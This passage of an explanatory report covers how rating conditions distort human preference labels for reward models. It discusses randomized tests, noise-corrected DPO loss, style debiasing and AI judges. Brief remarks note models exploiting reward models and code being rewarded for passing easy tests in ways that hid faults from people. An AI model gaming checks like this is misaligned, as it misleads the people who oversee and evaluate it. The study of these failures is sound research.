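In a stronger test, the developer takes items with known answers, assigns a rating condition at random and compares the share of correct judgments under each condition. Because the answers are known, an error that every rater makes lowers measured accuracy instead of raising agreement. Random assignment also rules out other explanations for a difference, such as harder items in the evening or slower raters on one project.

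To test the effect of a timer, the developer might give each rater a 15-minute limit on some days and a 30-minute limit on others, in random order. To test the effect of position in the shift, the software would place each gold item at random near the start or the end. To test the effect of answer style, the developer would need two versions of the same answer, with identical claims but different wording, and would show each rater only one. Instructing a model to "be assertive" would not be enough to produce these versions, because in Hosking and colleagues' experiment that instruction changed the content of answers as well as their tone.

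The number of judgments needed in each group depends mostly on the size of the fall that the developer wants to detect:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 73% takes about 7,500 judgments per group, a fall to 70% takes about 1,250, and a fall to 65% takes about 330.

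These figures assume independent judgments. If each rater provides 25 judgments in only one condition, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the developer would need 2.2 times as many judgments, or about 2,750 from 110 raters per group. Having each rater work under both conditions avoids most of this increase, because the developer can compare each rater's judgments across the two conditions.

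An overall average can hide the effect of style. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time when both answers sound equally confident. Their accuracy might fall to 60% when the false answer sounds more confident and rise to 86% when the true answer does. If each of these cases makes up half of the test, average accuracy is 73%, only two points below 75%, even though accuracy fell 15 points in the first case. The developer should report the two cases separately.

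Random assignment is also useful for poems or advice, where no answer is known to be right. If a shorter time limit changes which poem raters prefer, the limit has affected the data. The test can't show which preference is better, but the developer could ask the hurried raters to choose again without a limit.

### Records that make the tests possible

To run these checks later, or to let others run them, a dataset needs more than a prompt, two outputs and a choice. It should keep:

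- a code for each rater, and each rater's separate judgments, including ties and skipped items
- the time at which each item appeared and each answer arrived, with the start of the session and any breaks
- the side on which each output appeared, and the version of the form and instructions
- the time limit, the method of payment and any AI help on the screen
- the conditions that the developer assigned at random, and the odds of each
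- the gold and repeat items, and the raters whom the developer removed, with the reason

*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) adds that researchers should state how they chose their gold items, how often these appeared and what score raters needed to stay. Without a record of removals, nobody can check whether the removed raters were careless or just had unusual preferences.

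Public datasets rarely include all this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used ones lack repeat items, reworded versions of the same item or timing records. Few have several judgments per comparison, according to Huang and colleagues, and some of those, like HelpSteer2, leave out rater identities. Some smaller datasets have fuller records. Abdulmumin and colleagues released the time of every label, and de Langis and colleagues released records of how raters read. *dopanim* (2024), a set of animal photographs, includes labelling times, error tables for individual raters and their questionnaire answers.

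## Collecting and using feedback more safely

A developer who finds that a rating condition distorts judgments can improve the condition, correct the labels afterwards, or rely less on human raters. Improving the condition is usually safest, because no later correction can supply evidence that raters never looked at, but better conditions tend to cost more per judgment.

### Raters, time and the right to abstain

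It can be worth paying much more to have an item judged by someone who can check it. On science questions as hard as GPQA's, experts would pick the right one of two answers about 77% of the time and skilled outsiders about 56%. If their errors are random, the number of judgments needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. That factor is 3.4 for the experts and 69 for the outsiders, so one expert judgment is worth about 20 from outsiders. If the outsiders share an error, adding more of them won't correct it.

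Experts may cost more or less than 20 times as much, depending on who they are. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited by a data company and $1,000 for those at a large law firm. Raters for *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges of long videos, earned $8.23 an hour on average. At these rates, the data company's lawyers cost about 15 times as much as the video raters, and the law-firm lawyers cost over 120 times as much.

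A developer can also choose a rater with no stake in the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the replies, a question he credits to John Schulman. Someone else has less reason to reward flattery. But separating the two jobs is hardly practical for chats with several turns, because somebody has to keep the conversation going in real time.

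Time limits should depend on how much work an item requires. At the reading speeds reported earlier, comparing two 500-word poems takes about six minutes, while comparing two 500-word medical answers containing 20 claims in total would take about 26 minutes if each claim needed a one-minute search. A developer could run a small untimed pilot for each type of item, set the limit above the time the slowest careful raters take, and pay for the expected time. The experiments on time limits described earlier did not vary the limit with difficulty, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than a direct test.

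Some raters will still be unable to judge an item, no matter how much time they have. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to compare each pair of movements by a simulated walking figure. People could prefer either movement, call them equal, or answer "cannot tell". The researchers discarded pairs for which "cannot tell" was the most common answer, which removed at most 27 of the 200 pairs in any round.

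Answers of "equal" and "cannot tell" should affect training differently. Metcalf and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each output, which pulls the two scores together. A "cannot tell" answer contains no information about the outputs, so it should not change the scores.

Letting raters abstain when they would otherwise guess can give a developer more information from fewer labels. Suppose raters can judge 60% of items with 90% accuracy and have to guess on the rest. If the form forces an answer, 100 judgments are 74% accurate on average and hold as much information as 23 perfect ones. If raters abstain instead of guessing, the remaining 60 judgments hold as much information as 38 perfect ones.

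If an abstention pays as much as a full judgment, raters will be tempted to abstain on anything long, and if it pays nothing, they will guess. A modest payment for the time spent reading would weaken both incentives. Sending the skipped items to a specialist would keep the dataset from gradually losing its hardest items.

### Splitting the verdict

A rater who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to judge parts of it. For *VisExMEM* (2026), annotators checked image captions claim by claim and could answer "cannot judge" for a single claim, so their judgments on the rest of the caption were still usable. An AI model split the captions into claims without seeing the images, so the way it split them could not reveal which parts were wrong.

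Splitting also forces the developer to specify the criteria. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* observes that developers often leave these open on purpose, especially with experts, and expect the reward model to learn them from raters' choices. But even experts take shortcuts with citations, so the paper suggests clear rubrics, or tools that show the key passages of cited sources.

In the best direct test of rubric scoring against pairwise comparison, rubrics did worse. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, either scored the documents against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time and the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The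 median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

Length explains much of the gap. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which document was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share leaves the comparisons at about 56%, close to the rubrics' uncorrected 54%. Some of the extra length may have reflected real quality, since a thorough legal analysis takes more words. The intended levels were also an imprecise standard. An AI judge told the top level from the middle one only 69% of the time.

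The rubrics did poorly mainly because two documents of different quality got the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. For example, if a criterion is only whether a memo mentions a deadline, a memo that also explains what the deadline means for the client earns no extra points. Split questions therefore suit facts, citations and explicit instructions better than depth or judgment. *SCORE* (2026) likewise found that raters agreed more on concrete attributes. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform a comparison rather than replace it, but they have not tested this.

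### Evening out style

If raters see both answers in the same style, they can't choose by formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes how such pairs were made for RM-Bench, a test for reward models. A language model rewrote each detailed, formatted answer as detailed plain text and as a short answer, so any right answer could be paired with a wrong one in the same style.

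Removing bold formatting before raters see a pair is easy and loses little. Rewriting for length is riskier, because the rewrite may drop a caveat or correct a mistake that the rater should have seen. Lambert also stresses that preference data works best when it comes from the model under training or a close relative, and a rewritten answer is no longer entirely that model's output. A reward model trained only on matched pairs does not learn when a list helps the reader.

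A developer can add pairs of responses that differ only in style and label them as ties. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that such pairs make a model less dependent on irrelevant features without weakening what it learns about the relevant ones. The proof covers a simplified mathematical model, and someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant.

### Dropping and down-weighting labels

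The simplest remedy after collecting labels is to discard the doubtful ones, and developers do this on a large scale. Lambert describes contracts of around $500,000 in which the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) kept only pairs on which at least 70% of annotators agreed, which cut about 14,000 pairs to 9,100. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus.

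It is less clear that this helps. Metcalf and colleagues found that training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the result. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, tested deletion on data in which about 2% of pairs were falsely labelled to favour a version of a text with bold or lists over the plain one. Deleting the biased pairs removed the reward model's bias toward formatting but lowered its accuracy on all four parts of a standard test, by 4 to 8 points. The drop is surprisingly large, since the planted pairs held no information about content, and some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

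Filtering by agreement can also erase minority views. Suppose 65% of people want a detailed reply to some kind of question and 35% want a brief one. Five raters judge each pair of replies, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which at least four agree. This discards about half of the pairs, and the detailed reply wins 89% of those that remain. Nobody's opinion has changed, but the score gap that a reward model learns more than triples, from 0.6 to 2.1.

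Down-weighting raters, as in the method of Huang and colleagues, is gentler than removing them but still reduces the influence of those who disagree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that people may apply different standards to subjective tasks. Removing raters for conduct such as copying text or failing gold items is safer than removing them for disagreeing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which sought varied preferences, relied more on giving struggling raters extra guidance than on removing them.

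### Correcting the loss for random flips

Developers can also keep every label and change the formula that training minimises. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that allows for a known share of flipped labels:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L(h) − e × L(−h)) / (1 − 2e)

Here h is how much higher the model scores the recorded winner than the recorded loser, and e is the share of labels that flip at random, which must be below one half. L(h) is the ordinary loss, ln(1 + exp(−h)), and L(−h) is the loss with the label reversed. The formula subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels, and dividing by 1 − 2e restores the scale. It works for both DPO and reward models.

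Suppose the model scores the truly better output 1 point higher and 20% of labels flip. The uncorrected loss is L(1) = 0.31 when the label is right and L(−1) = 1.31 when it has flipped. The corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it has flipped. Weighted 80 to 20, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the uncorrected loss on a clean label. This holds for any score difference h, because the L(−h) terms cancel and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that flip.

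In effect, the correction multiplies each recorded share's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2e). In the earlier example, random flips reduced A's share from 90% to 74%, and the correction restores it to 90%.

The multiplication does harm when raters share the same error. In the earlier example of a confident false answer, raters chose the true answer 38% of the time instead of 73%. A developer who assumes 20% random flips will adjust 38% to 30%, which increases the false answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.87 units. The formula can't move a share across 50%, so it can't fix a ranking that most raters got wrong.

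Experiments support this. When Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task on writing positive film reviews, ordinary DPO scored 0.88. The corrected version scored 0.99, matching DPO trained on clean labels. Luo and colleagues found smaller gains on a broader set of prompts. They measured win rates against a model trained on clean labels, so 50% would mean full recovery.

| Labels flipped at random | Ordinary DPO | Corrected DPO, given the true rate |
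|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% |

The correction recovered most of what was lost when 10% of labels were flipped, but only about a third at 30%. One possible reason is that the corrected training loss keeps falling as the gap h grows, which pushes a model that memorises its labels to widen every gap, including the wrong ones. In simulations, Luo and colleagues also made the flips depend on a feature unrelated to quality. The learned preference then pointed further from the true one, and the correction barely changed this error (0.592 with it, 0.591 without).

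In practice nobody knows e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values from 0.05 to 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels, but those labels contain the same shared errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from item to item. Such a method could in principle use the timer or the hour of the shift to estimate that rate, but the developer would need items with known answers to learn how often each condition reverses a choice.

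### Taking style out of the reward model

When developers know which feature misled raters, they can train the reward model to depend on it less. Wang and colleagues did this by reweighting 74,508 training pairs. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the reward model's errors on three parts of RM-Bench. They then solved for the weights that should reduce its reliance on style and retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

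| RM-Bench pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points where style misleads and fell by 14 where it helps. The new reward model had mostly stopped using style as a cue, and the slight drop on matched pairs suggests that it was no better at judging content. This may still be useful, because a model under training can easily produce length and formatting, but it doesn't replace the checks raters didn't do.

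The reweighting also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer, from 96% to 52% when the proper answer was the longer or more formatted one. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as examples of a preference for length and cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring their weight to 1 removed about two-thirds of the drop. A version with separate targets for each subject nearly avoided the problem but lost 4.3 points on a second benchmark.

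*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that earlier corrections for length often improved accuracy in cases where length misleads but reduced it where length helps. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids retraining by suppressing internal features linked to formatting while the reward model runs. Across six reward models, it raised accuracy in cases where style misleads by an average of 7.3 points and preserved overall performance.

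Li and colleagues, who tested deletion, also trained a language model with their corrected reward model. Their method adds a penalty when a small classifier can predict from the reward model's internal state which answer is longer. The resulting model averaged 66.2% on nine ability tests and its answers were 679 tokens long, compared with 63.3% and 754 tokens with a popular uncorrected reward model. Simply subtracting points for length lowered the average to 61.4%. The preferred answers in their training data were shorter on average, yet an ordinary reward model still gave longer answers higher scores, so a reward model can have biases that don't come from its raters.

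All these methods work only on biases that the developer can name or measure. Training several reward models and averaging their scores does not remove this limit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites earlier work in which averaging reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because the models often shared systematic errors.

### Replacing raters

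An AI judge doesn't get tired, rush to earn more, or become distressed, and tone doesn't affect the result of an automated test. But people still decide what the judge or the test should reward.

| Substitute | Conditions that disappear | How people's errors return | New shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Fatigue, haste, distress | Through the human labels that developers use to train or validate it | One judge's habits, applied to every item |
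| Written rubric | Much of the doubt about what "better" means | Through the experts who choose and weight the criteria | Whatever the authors left out |
| Automatic check | Nearly all, for the property checked | Through the people who write the tests | Outputs that pass the test and fail the purpose |

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its judgments with people's. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), an AI judge using a checklist agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.62), though less well on some questions of style. Such agreement is reassuring only if the annotators worked under good conditions, because a judge that catches faults they all missed will look unreliable.

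AI judges also make mistakes that people don't. The judges in *PlaylistEval* tended to favour an answer for its position on the page, while human raters making the same kind of comparison showed no such preference. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this bias. Problems in the content that a judge consistently misses are harder to detect, and because one judge may score millions of outputs, the same error may be repeated many times.

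Rubrics concentrate the risk of error in a few people. If a tired rubric author leaves out a criterion, every score that should have depended on it is spoiled, whereas a tired rater spoils only some labels. Experts wrote and reviewed the legal rubrics, but most of the criteria still failed to separate good work from mediocre work.

Automatic checks are the strongest substitute where they apply. Lambert gives the example of asking for a poem in which every sentence starts with g. A developer can produce the preferred poem by giving a model the full request and the rejected one by leaving out the rule, so no rater is needed. But checking the letters doesn't show whether the poem is good. In the coding experiment described earlier, rewarding programs for passing two easy tests made their faults harder for people to spot.

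Metcalf and colleagues' experiment with a simulated figure shows that a formula can help most late in training, when the movements are all close to the target and people have trouble choosing between them. At that stage, figures trained on people's choices reached 53% to 80% of the performance achieved by training directly on the task's own reward, while figures trained on the formula's automatic labels reached 60% to 96%. The comparison favours the formula, which supplied both the labels and the final score. Even so, human feedback had done better after the first round, when most movements looked random.

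Mixing human and AI judgments may work better than using either alone. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, then chose the mix with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on that mix outperformed those trained on only one kind of label. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

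*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to save money by calling an expensive AI judge only when the reward model is uncertain. This works for random errors in the feedback, which leave the reward model uncertain. But if raters share an error, the reward model can be confidently wrong, and the case would never reach the stronger judge.

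### Spending the same hours two ways

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 45 minutes of rating time per comparison. That is enough for 15 quick judgments of 3 minutes each or three careful ones of 15 minutes each, with the majority deciding. Suppose also that quick judgments are right 70% of the time on average and careful ones 80%.

If errors are random and equally likely on every item, quick judgments are the better choice. But errors could also cluster while the averages stay the same. Suppose that in a fifth of comparisons, the worse answer makes a better first impression, and quick raters are right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% for careful raters. On the rest, quick raters are right 80% of the time and careful raters 82.5%.

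| Share of majority votes that are right | 15 quick judgments | 3 careful judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 95% | 90% |
| Shared error, all comparisons | 81% | 89% |
| Shared error, only the misleading fifth | 5% | 78% |

The same reversal occurs if the developer collects one label per comparison and relies on the reward model to average them. A thousand hours of work produces 20,000 quick labels or 4,000 careful ones. If errors are random, the quick labels hold about 2.2 times as much information. If errors are shared, a reward model trained on the quick labels scores the worse answer 0.85 units higher in the misleading fifth of comparisons, while one trained on the careful labels scores the better answer higher by the same amount.

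Splitting the budget by type of item does better than either plan. If the developer could recognise the misleading comparisons and send only those to careful raters, 95% of majority votes would be right for the same number of rater hours. Recognising three-quarters of them would give 92%. Disagreement among quick raters won't identify the misleading comparisons, because a 70–30 split for the wrong answer looks the same as a 70–30 split for the right one. The developer has to sort by content instead, for example by sending every answer that contains a dose, a citation or a calculation to someone with the time and knowledge to check it.
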